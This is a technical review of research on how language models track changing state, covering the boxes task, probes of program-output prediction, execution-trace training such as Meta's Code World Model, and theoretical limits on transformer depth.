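In the last situation, the apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1.

| Text | Box 0 should contain | Box 1 should contain | What the model records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | peach | each object's link to its box |
| Remove the peach in Box 1 | apple | nothing | a removal tag on "peach" |
| Put the peach in Box 0 | apple, peach | nothing | a link between the peach and Box 0 |

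When asked about Box 0, the model collects all these records, including one that links the peach to Box 0 and another that marks the peach as removed. To answer correctly, it has to account for the fact that the removal came first. If the removal record overrides the link, the model answers only "the apple", as the 13B model did in 62% of such texts.

Erasing the tag helped least in this situation. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the need to put the two updates in order, which erasing a tag can't do. The 70B model's 50% correction rate means little, because the model made this mistake in only about three of the 300 texts. All the correction rates are for whichever single layer worked best.

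The results support the theory more strongly for the 13B model, where all three predictions came true, than for the 70B model. The 70B model almost always handled the returned object correctly, so it must have some way of taking the order or the new box into account. It failed most often on removals from the wrong box, but the right answer is also least clear there, because someone who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" could reasonably assume that the writer got the number wrong and that the hat is gone. The model's 27% failure rate with two identical objects is better evidence of a global tag, because those texts are unambiguous.

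### Why the model doesn't scan through the updates

By contrast, transformers trained to compose permutations combine updates step by step across their layers, in an associative scan. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the boxes task explains the difference. The text already contains the objects' names, so the model can copy them, and each update, unlike a permutation, names the object it affects.

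This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to repeat the experiments with Kim and Schuster's instruction to move "the contents" of a box, which requires the model to work out what was inside. Wording may also be only part of the reason. The permutation models were specially trained to give the state at every position, whereas ordinary text rarely requires a complete state. The redirected lookup that Oh and Demberg found after swaps in pretrained Gemma and Llama models also leaves part of the computation until the model answers, and it relies on a small set of attention heads.

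The study is also a limited guide to current systems. Its main models date from 2023 and 2024, and CodeLlama did poorly on the full task. Given only text to complete, with no instructions or examples, it answered at most 28.5% correctly, even when the researchers left out empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B with two worked examples got 91% right after one update to the box and 57% after seven, but most of the internal analysis used prompts without examples. Some effects of removal on neighbouring boxes disappeared in CodeLlama when the prompt included examples, so the mechanism may depend on the prompt.

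None of the models wrote out intermediate steps. Doing so could help because each step covers less text, so the more precise information at the box's number would fade less. However, *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that even models that write out steps may not follow the order of the text. They tried to pick out the updates to one entity, combine them, and then do the same for the next. This works if each update shifts a single entity by some number, but a swap makes one entity's position depend on another's. Models that struggled with the task often failed to update the state coherently after a swap.

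### Tracking in everyday stories

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that the boxes task is more like running a program than reading. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room. In one, Anna puts a postcard into a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts it into the box. The question is where one of the objects ended up.

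The researchers also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They excluded people who scored below 50%, and the rest averaged 75% when naming the place and 79% when choosing between options. When naming the place, they got 87% right for stories with one object in one place and 65% for stories with three objects and three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

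The researchers tested most models by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, one where someone picks up the object from the right place and one where they pick it up from a wrong place. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, barely above guessing, to the human level with 410 million and 89.6% with 12 billion. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were almost perfect at every level of complexity. Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models were not relying on where objects usually go.

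The comparison with humans favours the models in one respect. A transformer can attend to every word of the story while it answers, but the participants apparently had to rely on memory. Kim and Schuster had suggested that a fair comparison would let people reread the text. Drożdż and Heilbron set the time limits because they wanted to measure ordinary reading rather than careful problem-solving.

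This result challenges the idea that tracking requires billions of parameters and a lot of code in the training data. However, Pythia and OLMo 2, the two open families that Drożdż and Heilbron tested at several sizes, were both trained on some code. The result doesn't conflict with Tang and colleagues' account of how models track objects because, as Drożdż and Heilbron point out, their own tests can't identify the method a model uses.

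The stories also require less than the boxes task. In all the sample stories in the paper, the correct answer is the last place where someone put the object. A model can find it from the last sentence in which someone moves the object, without combining several updates or keeping track of other objects. To list the contents of a box, a model has to find several objects and leave out any that have been removed. In a harder story, Anna might put the scarf into a bag and then empty the bag into a drawer, so that the last sentence to mention the scarf would give the wrong place.

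## Predicting a program's output without writing out the steps

A model can often name a short program's output immediately, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it ran the program internally. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied this with pairs of programs that carry out the same updates in different forms. (Another version of the paper is titled *From Brewing to Resolution*.) Here is a simplified version of one pair, first as a loop:

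```
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
```

and then "unrolled", with every update written out. The table lists the lines of the unrolled version and what a and b hold after each one:

| Line | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| `a, b = 3, 4` | 3 | 4 |
| `a, b = b, a + 1` | 4 | 4 |
| `a, b = b, a + 1` | 4 | 5 |
| `a, b = b, a + 1` | 5 | 5 |
| `a, b = b, a + 1` | 5 | 6 |

Each update sets a to the value of b and sets b to the old value of a plus 1. Both versions end with a equal to 5.

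A model could reach 5 by following the four updates. It could also use the fact that any two updates together add 1 to each variable. Four updates then add 2, so the model could compute 3 + 2 without representing the states in between. Or it could guess a number slightly above the starting value because it saw many similar loops in training.

### When the answer is readable and when the model can use it

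Chen and colleagues wrote 24,300 short programs with single-digit answers. Each prompt ends with the unfinished comment "The value of result is", so the model has to answer next, without writing out steps. They tested 16 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and studied the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B most closely.

They took two measurements at the last token of the prompt. For the first, they trained a linear probe at every layer to pick the correct digit, with an extra option for "not a single digit". They count the answer as available from the first layer where the probe is correct.

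The second measurement, context-stripped decoding, is a form of activation patching that tests whether the model's own later layers can use the vector. For the loop above, one would run the model on the whole program and save the vector at the last token after, say, layer 12. One would then run the model on the comment alone, without the code, and put the saved vector in the same place. If the remaining layers answer 5, they can get the answer from that vector without looking back at the program. The comment alone already makes some digits more likely, especially 1, so Chen and colleagues subtract this preference:

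corrected score = score with the saved vector − score without it.

An answer counts as ready at the first layer where the probe and the stripped run are both right. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answers became ready an average of 10.7 layers after they became available, a gap of 38% of the model's depth. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

Some gap is guaranteed, because an answer can't count as ready until the probe is right. But even without that requirement, the probe was right at the same layer as the stripped run or earlier in 74.2% of programs. When the researchers counted only answers that stayed correct for two or three layers in a row, the average gap was still around ten layers.

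It is less clear that the model has computed an answer by the time a probe can read it, because a linear probe can do some arithmetic itself. Suppose the vector contains the starting value x and the amount to add, y, as two separate numbers. The probe can give each digit k the score

2k(x + y) − k²,

which is highest when k = x + y. For each k, this is just a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant, so a linear probe could read 5 from a vector that contains only 3 and 2. The later layers could also finish the sum during the stripped run, but then the model would at least be doing the work.

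### Answers that form and disappear

Chen and colleagues sorted the programs into four outcomes:

- Resolved: the answer became ready and the model gave it.
- Overprocessed: the answer became ready, but the model gave a different one.
- Misresolved: the answer never became ready, and the late layers settled on a wrong digit.
- Unresolved: the answer never became ready, and the late layers settled on no digit.

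The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It leaves out programs for which the probe was never right, at most 5.9% of any type.

| Type of program | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along unchanged | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Unrolled loop | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
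| Nested function calls | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |

The overprocessed programs are the most surprising because the model seems to have had a usable answer and lost it. Some of these cases could be luck, since both measurements only have to pick the right digit at one of 28 layers. To check, Chen and colleagues mixed the vector from the layer where the answer became ready into the vector two layers later. This corrected 45.8% of the overprocessed loops they tested, so many of those vectors contained something useful. But the same intervention also did considerable damage, leaving only 68% of the resolved loops correct.

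Even when the answer never became ready, the model was correct on 20.3% of loops and 15.0% of unrolled loops. Including the resolved programs, its overall accuracy was about 42% on loops and 34% on their unrolled versions.

### Where the loop and its twin part

The probe could read the answer at similar depths in both forms, but the answer became ready in 67% of the loops and only 55% of the unrolled versions. This is odd if the model follows the updates one by one, because the unrolled version lists every update. Chen and colleagues did not test why, but one possible explanation is that the loop includes the number of repetitions. A model can use that 4 directly in a shortcut such as 3 + 4/2, but in the unrolled version it has to count the lines first.

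The difference was largest for programs that update two variables together, like the example. In 107 such pairs, the model's vectors for the two forms supported the right digit about equally up to layer 21. From layer 22 on, the vectors for the loop version supported it more strongly, mainly because of what the MLPs added.

The researchers then took 70 pairs in which the model had got the unrolled version wrong and copied MLP outputs from its run on the loop into its run on the unrolled version.

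| What they copied | Share of the gap in the right digit's score that closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26, from the loop twin | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, from the loop twin | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | none |
| Attention output at layer 26, from the loop twin | 10.9% | none |

The late MLPs therefore account for much of the loop's advantage in this model. But both twins have the same answer, so the copied output may already contain the finished 5. The experiment shows where the model strengthens the answer but doesn't show how it computed the effect of four updates.

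### Values already visible in the text

Suppose the unrolled program had only two updates. The variable a would then end up holding 4, which already appears in the first line. The only numbers in the program are 3, 4 and 1, so a probe that detected these three and picked one at random would be right a third of the time, compared with a tenth for guessing among the ten digits. This requires no trace of the program's execution, so in this case a probe has to beat one third to show that a vector contains the computed value.

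Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, applied this stricter baseline to real Python functions. They ran the code to record a variable's final value, then tested whether probes could read that value from four code models, focusing on questions the models got wrong. For three of the models, the probe was 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among ten possible values. Guessing among the values visible in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, and the probes were only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as that. None of the four results was clearly above this baseline.

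The probes' predictions matched the variable's final value 25% of the time and the most recently written value 12% of the time, so the probes may have detected something about the execution. In the boxes task, however, they identified an object's original location with 54% to 87% accuracy and its current one with at most 29%. This fits what Tang and colleagues found when they looked for the current contents of every box.

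*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, shows that probes can beat the baseline when the tasks don't change. Each text pairs eight names with eight tasks and then asks about one name. The researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the name in the question. A probe that only detects which tasks are in the text would be right one time in eight, but the probes did better in 15 of 16 models. They also often read the right task when the model gave a wrong one. However, when a later instruction replaced a task, their accuracy on the model's mistakes fell close to the baseline.

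These results don't prove that models never compute the values. A model that answers wrongly may not have computed the right value, so it is hard to find evidence of the computation in its mistakes. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested six models on programs whose answers do not appear in the text. When the models answered wrongly, the probes recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the baseline predicts. But the probes never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers, which often ranked the right value second. The model's output therefore already reflected much of what the probes found. The researchers regard the weak results on real code as a limit of their method.

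### What the baseline means for earlier claims

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer to write programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid only before and after each program. They could still use probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it after each instruction.

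Jin and Rinard checked whether the vectors stored only a list of instructions, with the probes running the program themselves. They trained new probes on the states that would result if the instructions had different meanings. In the loop example, these would be the values a would take if "+ 1" meant "+ 2". If the vectors contained only a list of instructions, both kinds of probe would do equally well. The new probes did worse, which is good evidence that the vectors contained more than a list.

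However, the control doesn't show how well a probe could score with an easy guess. Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one instruction ahead, and the best scored 79.2 out of 100. Repeating the true current state would have scored 83.9, because the robot's state often changes little from one instruction to the next. For two instructions ahead, the probe did slightly better, scoring 77.3 against 75.6 for repeating the current state. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, since it had to find the current state first, but it shows that a high score can be misleading without the right baseline.

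The same caution applies to the early layers in Chen and colleagues' study, which compared its probes with guessing among all the digits rather than only those in the program. When a program only passes a value along, the answer is normally visible from the start, and the probe first gave the right answer after about 10% of the model's depth, compared with 19% for arithmetic. Early availability is therefore weakest as evidence of execution in programs that only pass a value along, where it came earliest.

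### Asking for the steps as well as the output

Researchers can also ask a model about the intermediate values. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* that a consistent model should not get the output right if it gets the program's path wrong. The shortcut 3 + 2 is a counterexample, since it gives the right output without any of the steps. A correct output with incorrect steps is therefore a sign of either a guess or a shortcut, which can be valid.

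*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 60 programming problems, each with several programs that solve it in different ways. It also included 243 questions about intermediate values, such as what a variable holds after the second round of a loop. The table shows results for five of the models. The first two columns are for prompts that asked for the answer directly, and the last is for prompts that asked the model to work step by step.

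| Model | Outputs, direct | Intermediate values, direct | Intermediate values, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 19.0% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 95.7% | 9.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 89.8% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 53.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5 "superficial execution". GPT-5 still scored 84.6% on a stricter measure, which requires the right output for every version of a problem. But Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 don't show this collapse, and even the older Claude 3.7 answered 61.9% of the intermediate questions directly. It seems unlikely that GPT-5 and o3 are so much worse at tracking the steps than a weaker model. They may have handled the direct prompt differently, and Gao and colleagues don't report whether the models' built-in reasoning was switched off.

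*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off in October 2026, using 400 cases, mostly from programming contests. For each case, the model had to predict the output of a short run and a longer run, then the values of several variables in the longer run, both partway through a loop and just after it.

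| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
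| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper doesn't report how often a model got both the output and the intermediate values right in the same case, but the totals give a minimum for how often it got only the output right. In the long runs, GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning got 130 outputs right but the values inside the loop right in only 30 cases, so it failed the question about the loop in at least 100 of the 130 cases. The minimum was 57 of 58 correct outputs for DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning and 46 of 308 for GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning.

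A model that gives the right output immediately usually can't state the values along the way. Part of the difference arises because the questions about those values require several exact answers in a fixed format. For example, one program loops over 1,002 characters and prints 251502. The question about the values after the loop requires that number and two others, so it is harder than the question about the output, even for a model that has executed every step.

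### Partial computation and learned patterns

The evidence suggests that models use both computation and pattern recognition, in proportions that depend on the program. Pure recall is unlikely to explain the results on short programs, because Chen, Guo and colleagues randomised the names and varied the values, and the model's later layers could still often produce the answer from a single vector after the code was removed.

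In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of resolved programs also fell from 42.6% to 12.6% as the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, and from 61.1% to 2.5% as nested function calls went from one level to three. A model with a fixed number of layers would show this pattern if it ran out of layers before finishing the computation, but longer programs may also simply be less familiar.

Other results fit better with learned patterns than with step-by-step execution. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning did about as well on long runs as on short ones, which would be unexpected if it executed each step. Gao and colleagues found that models tended to predict outputs best for code written by models from their own family, so a familiar style helps even when the programs do the same thing. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave a correct answer that had never become ready, the answer was often already in the text,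 at least in programs that only passed a value along or chose a branch.

None of this shows that a model updates the values one step at a time, from 3 and 4 to 4 and 4 and so on to 5 and 6. Chen, Guo and colleagues probed only for the final answer, so their results are compatible with step-by-step execution, the shortcut 3 + 2, or a mixture of the two. A better test would be to find a vector that seems to hold the state after two updates, 4 and 5, and change the 4 to a 7. If the model continues from that state, its answer should change from 5 to 8.

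## Writing the state down after every step of a program

If a model writes out the values of a program's variables after every update, it doesn't have to work through the whole run inside its layers. This written record is called an execution trace. In the earlier loop example, once the model has written "a = 4, b = 5" after the second update, it can work out the third from those two numbers and one line of code. Traces make long runs much more reliable, but they also create new problems. The model can copy the wrong line from the program or run out of space before the program ends.

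### One long computation becomes many short ones

A transformer runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. Suppose a model needs four layers to apply one update. Applying a thousand updates one after another in a single pass would take 4,000 layers, but a model that writes down the state after each update needs only four.

The TC0 limit on transformers with a fixed number of layers therefore applies only when the model has to answer immediately. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed depth can solve NC1-complete problems, such as the S5 word problem, if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. The proofs also show that, with polynomially many steps, two layers can compute anything a polynomial-size circuit can.

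Those proofs show that suitable weights exist, and Huang and colleagues proved that training can find them. They studied a one-layer transformer without position numbers. Its input is a chain of instructions, each defining a variable by applying an update to the previous one, and the model writes out the variables' values in order. To write the next value, it has to find the value it wrote last and the instruction for the next variable. In the trained models, attention concentrated on these two places.

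How far the method works beyond the training length depends on how many updates lead from one given state to another. In some tasks, only one does. For example, when adding modulo 6, only adding 3 leads from 2 to 5. A model trained on short problems of this kind also solves much longer ones. In other tasks, many updates lead to the same new state. If the state is the position of one object among five, 24 of the 120 permutations move it from first place to third. For these tasks, the proof covers problems only up to a constant multiple of the training length, because some attention stays on irrelevant instructions, and longer problems contain more of them.

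Huang and colleagues also proved that a model can overcome this by training on its own traces. At each stage, the model trains on traces it wrote for problems of one length, then solves problems twice as long. Ten stages multiply the length by about a thousand, up to the maximum their setup allows. Their experiments on S5 showed the same gradual extension.

### A model trained on execution traces

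*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, an open transformer with 32 billion parameters. Source code rarely shows what a program does when it runs, so Meta ran Python code and recorded the local variables before each line executed. The training data included these traces for more than 120 million functions, as well as for solutions to programming contests and tests from real software projects.

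One of Meta's examples is a function that copies its first input, a, into y. It runs a loop b times, with a counter i that starts at 0, and adds y times i to y each time. It then returns y. The table shows the trace for a = 1 and b = 3. The model writes the trace from top to bottom, alternating between the variables and the next line of code. Two dots mean a value has not changed.

| a | b | y | i | Next line |
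|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | | `def f(a, b):` |
| .. | .. | | | `y = a` |
| .. | .. | 1 | | `for i in range(b):` |
| .. | .. | .. | 0 | `y += y * i` |
| .. | .. | .. | .. | `for i in range(b):` |
| .. | .. | .. | 1 | `y += y * i` |
| .. | .. | 2 | .. | `for i in range(b):` |
| .. | .. | .. | 2 | `y += y * i` |
| .. | .. | 6 | .. | `for i in range(b):` |
| .. | .. | .. | .. | `return y` |

The function returns 6. For each row, the model has to work out what the last line did to the variables and then decide which line runs next. The dots save space, but they mean the model sometimes has to look further back for a value. When it reaches `return y`, for instance, it has to find the 6 in the row above.

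Meta tested this data on smaller models with 8 billion parameters. Adding traces to the training data raised their score on CRUXEval-O, a test of predicting the output of short Python functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%. But it barely changed how often the models fixed bugs in real software (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them).

### Strings and unfinished traces

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined where the finished model goes wrong. When it wrote full traces of up to 8,000 tokens, it predicted 85.0% of the outputs correctly on CRUXEval-O and 91.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that Rahmani turned into an output-prediction test. (Meta's own test gave 87.7% on CRUXEval-O.)

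| | CRUXEval-O | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.0% | 91.4% |
| Wrong answer | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Trace too long to finish | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Share of all outputs that are strings | 46% | 17% |
| Share of wrong answers where the output is a string | 73% | 44% |

Strings, or pieces of text, caused a disproportionate share of the wrong answers in both tests. Rahmani then had the model apply several simple functions in a row. With numbers, lists and five other types of data, it got all 70 test cases right when each involved five functions. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five. The model applied single string functions correctly about 95% of the time, so if its errors were independent, its accuracy for five should have been about 79%.

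Rahmani attributes this to the way models cut text into tokens. One Python program splits the string "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs. On its own, "-." is a single token, but the tokenizer cuts the longer string into "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b". The separator's token never appears there, and the model split the string in the wrong place.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The functions for the other data types were easier, and some returned their input unchanged, while some of the string functions made the text longer with every step. Rahmani also rewrote the failed programs so that their traces would show more intermediate values and, for some operations, individual characters. This raised accuracy on five string functions from 25% to only 28%, and on CRUXEval-O from 85.0% to 90.4%. These gains may be slightly too high, because he reran only the failures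 and so could not detect correct answers that the rewriting would have made wrong.

Unfinished traces account for almost half of the failures on HumanEval. Some programs need long traces, such as those with nested loops or a loop over every character of a long string. But in at least one case, the model seems to have produced an endless trace for a short run. The program inserts items into a list while looping over part of it. Python loops over a copy of that part, so the program ends, and the correct output has only three items, although Rahmani describes this as an infinite loop.

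### Miscopied commands and wrong updates

To test longer runs without strings or loops, Rahmani used the S5 task that Siems and colleagues wrote as Python code. Each program gives five variables starting values and then rearranges those values 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 times, with commands such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The Code World Model writes each command and the state after it, and its answer counts as correct only if all five final values are right.

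Accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 commands. Rahmani read the traces and found that the first mistake was usually in a command the model wrote, rather than in the state, where one might expect a transformer to fail. Suppose a, b and c hold 2, 3 and 1, and the next command in the program is `a, b, c = b, a, c`, which should give 3, 2 and 1. If the model writes `a, b, c = c, a, b` instead, it will get 1, 2 and 3. It has updated the state correctly for the command it wrote, but that command isn't in the program, and every later state builds on the mistake.

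Rahmani confirmed this with a control that supplied the correct command at every step and had the model write only the states. Accuracy at 128 commands was 90%, or about one wrong update in 1,200 if errors are independent and never cancel out. The model can therefore update the state very reliably, and most of its failures on long programs come from miscopied commands.

The paper's claim that such models can follow the state for hundreds of steps goes beyond this evidence, since the longest test had 128. The sample program also gives two pairs of variables the same starting value, which makes the task slightly easier because confusing two equal values causes no error. Neither point affects the comparison, since the model was given the same task with and without the correct commands.

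The result also fits the theory. A transformer needs only a few layers to compute each new state from the last state and the next command. The depth limit no longer matters, but the model still has to find the right command in a long program.

### Why the next command is hard to find

A transformer has to use attention to find the current line of the program again, whereas a person could keep a finger on it. The transformer has two obvious ways to find the line.

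The model could look for the command it has just written and copy the one that follows, as an induction head does. This works only if that command appears once in the program. If the commands are random permutations of five variables, about 6% of the commands in an 8-command program also appear elsewhere in it, compared with about 65% in a 128-command program. Matching the last two or three commands would usually resolve the ambiguity, but training on short programs does little to teach a model to do this.

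The other way is to find each command by its position, such as the 57th command for the 57th step. But if the training programs had at most 30 commands, the model never had to find a 57th command during training. Rahmani didn't test which of these problems affects the Code World Model.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in theory. They used C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting, to describe what a transformer can learn. In earlier experiments, transformers tended to handle inputs longer than those in training when a C-RASP program could solve the task, and to fail when none could. Kraus and colleagues proved that C-RASP programs that write out their steps in a fixed vocabulary can still solve only problems in TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a model that writes out its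 steps for S5 in a fixed vocabulary should eventually fail on longer sequences, however long its training sequences were.

This result is compatible with the earlier proofs that written steps lift the depth limit. Those proofs show that a transformer with the right weights exists, whereas the new result concerns what an idealised form of training can learn from short examples and extend to any length.

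### Signposts and recorded changes

Kraus and colleagues solve this by letting the vocabulary grow with the problem. They give every place in the input its own marker, which they call a signpost. The swap example could then read "1: swap a and c, 2: swap c and e, 3: swap b and d". After step 2, the model writes the marker 3 and looks for the same marker in the input. Each marker occurs only once in the list, so the model can find the right step even if the same swap occurs elsewhere. During training, the markers start from a random number, so the model also practises with markers it will need for longer inputs.

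Signposts don't solve a second problem, which is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Suppose x starts at 2 and the trace later records x = 5, x = 3 and x = 5. A head that looks for x finds all these entries and has to pick the last. Kraus and colleagues avoid this by recording the old value with the new one:

- 2 → 5
- 5 → 3
- 3 → 5

The value 5 appears twice on the right and once on the left, so x has changed to 5 one more time than it has changed from 5, and must hold 5 now. The value 3 appears once on each side, so x no longer holds it. A head can count these by spreading its attention evenly over the entries for x, regardless of their order.

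The researchers proved that, with signposts and recorded changes, a transformer can learn to carry out any computation in a way that extends to longer inputs, and that the trace grows only in proportion to the running time. The proof again assumes idealised training and an unlimited supply of markers. The researchers point out that Huang and colleagues' result also relies on a growing set of identifiers. In that task, every step has its own variable name, which the model uses to find the next instruction.

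In practice, the improvement was much smaller than the theory allows. Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on S5 sequences of up to 30 or 50 updates and tested them on sequences up to twice as long. With signposts, the models succeeded up to about 1.7 times the training length, or roughly 50 updates after training on 30. Also recording changes improved the results further. On a simplified version of the task, models with signposts alone still made mistakes in updating the state on longer sequences, and recording the changes fixed this. These results come from the three best training runs for each format, selected partly by their scores on longer sequences, so a typical run would probably do worse.

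Signposts also helped three existing open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters without extra training. Each model received five worked examples that used ordinary numbers as markers. The signposts generally improved accuracy on S5 sequences of 10 to 30 updates, with larger gains on longer ones.

### Steps in hidden vectors and in parallel lines

Writing every step takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the steps but make them faster to produce. Two studies from 2026 show how this can affect the running state.

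One approach replaces the written steps with a few internal vectors that the model feeds back into itself without turning them into words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small transformer trained this way. The model starts with a number, and each update multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With two or three updates, they could read the intermediate results from the hidden vectors. For two updates, they also used activation patching to show that the model relied on the intermediate result. With four or more updates, they could usually read only the last one or two results, even when they gave the model up to 20 hidden steps instead of six.

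This worked because many of the updates destroy information. When the divisor is 50, for example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of what came before no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose some information. When Liang and Pan used 41, a prime number, no update lost any. Accuracy then dropped sharply on long sequences, and none of the intermediate results could be read from the hidden steps. They found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where they directly controlled how many updates were reversible. Permutations are always reversible, so S5 is the harder kind of task.

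The other approach writes several lines of text at once. *LatLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing model of this type, LCLM, which starts each line before finishing the one above. In the paper's tracking task, each line applies one of two permutations to the current state, so it needs the result of the line above. LCLM got every trace of up to 24 steps right in about a fifth of the usual number of rounds, but failed on nearly every trace of 32 steps.

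Zhang and colleagues then gave LCLM the correct input state for every line, and it completed all the 32-step traces. It could still apply each permutation but had lost track of the running state, which it had to recompute from the prompt because the previous result had not yet been written out. The Code World Model, by contrast, had the state in its context but copied the wrong command. LCLM's limit also depended on how long the researchers trained it, so 32 steps is not a fixed limit.

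Their own model, LatLM, can hold back a token until it is confident enough to write it. On this task it was correct at every length tested, but only by waiting for each result in turn, so it took as many rounds as writing one token at a time. Writing the state down lets a model continue from it, but errors carry forward too. When the researchers planted a wrong result in the previous line, LatLM gave that value a probability of about 90% as the input for the next line.

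### What a full trace costs

Meta compared four ways for the Code World Model to answer the CRUXEval-O questions:

| Method | Correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return value at once, in the trace format | 58.1% | not reported |
| Output at once, after some examples | 66.6% | not reported |
| Full execution trace | 87.7% | 497 |
| Reasoning in words | 94.3% | 1,164 |

Writing a full trace is much more accurate than answering immediately and takes less than half as much text as reasoning in words. Reasoning in words gave the best results, but this may be due more to training than to the format. In the final stage of training, the model practised reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Before that stage, full traces scored 87.3% and reasoning in words scored 83.3%. The final stage raised the score for reasoning in words by 11 points and left the score for traces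 almost unchanged.

These functions are short, and a trace grows with the number of lines the program executes, not with the length of its code. According to *CWM*, an average step on CRUXEval-O takes about 12 tokens for the variables and 11 for the line of code. At that rate, Rahmani's limit of 8,000 tokens allows at most 350 steps. A program that loops over 1,002 characters, like the one in the test of exact outputs, executes at least 2,000 lines, so its trace would need about 46,000 tokens. Programs with many variables or long lists take more tokens per step, even though unchanged values are replaced with dots.

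A model can save tokens by describing only the important steps. Some of Meta's training data consists of traces rewritten in ordinary English, which can skip the repeated parts of a loop. The model then has to work out the skipped updates internally, which is the difficulty the trace was meant to remove. The transformers that Siems and colleagues trained on occasional printed values handled these gaps poorly. For a transformer, a full trace is more reliable as long as it fits and the model can keep its place in the program.

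## Four levels of difficulty and the lengths at which models fail

Most lines of code do something simpler than a swap, such as storing a constant or adding to a total, which should be easier to track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts updates into four levels of difficulty and introduces StateBench, a benchmark that covers all four. Leading commercial models do well on the two easier levels. They fail on long inputs at the two harder levels, though some of these failures come from limits on how much a model can write before it answers.

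### Four kinds of update

| Level | Example in code | Basic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A constant set once ("r-trivial") | `let x = 4` | a switch that can turn on but not off |
| 2. A variable overwritten with a value ("aperiodic") | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | a memory cell that keeps the last value |
| 3. A variable changed by its own value (solvable) | `x = x + 5` | a counter that returns to zero |
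| 4. Two variables swapped ("general finite") | `x, y = y, x` | a group that doesn't break down further, such as A5 |

Each level includes the ones before it. The basic parts come from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem described earlier, and the hardest part a task needs determines the task's level.

At level 1, a state that has changed can never change back. An example is a record of whether a program has had any errors so far. At level 2, a variable can return to an earlier value, but repeating the same series of updates eventually stops making a difference. For example, running `x = 4` twice has the same effect as running it once.

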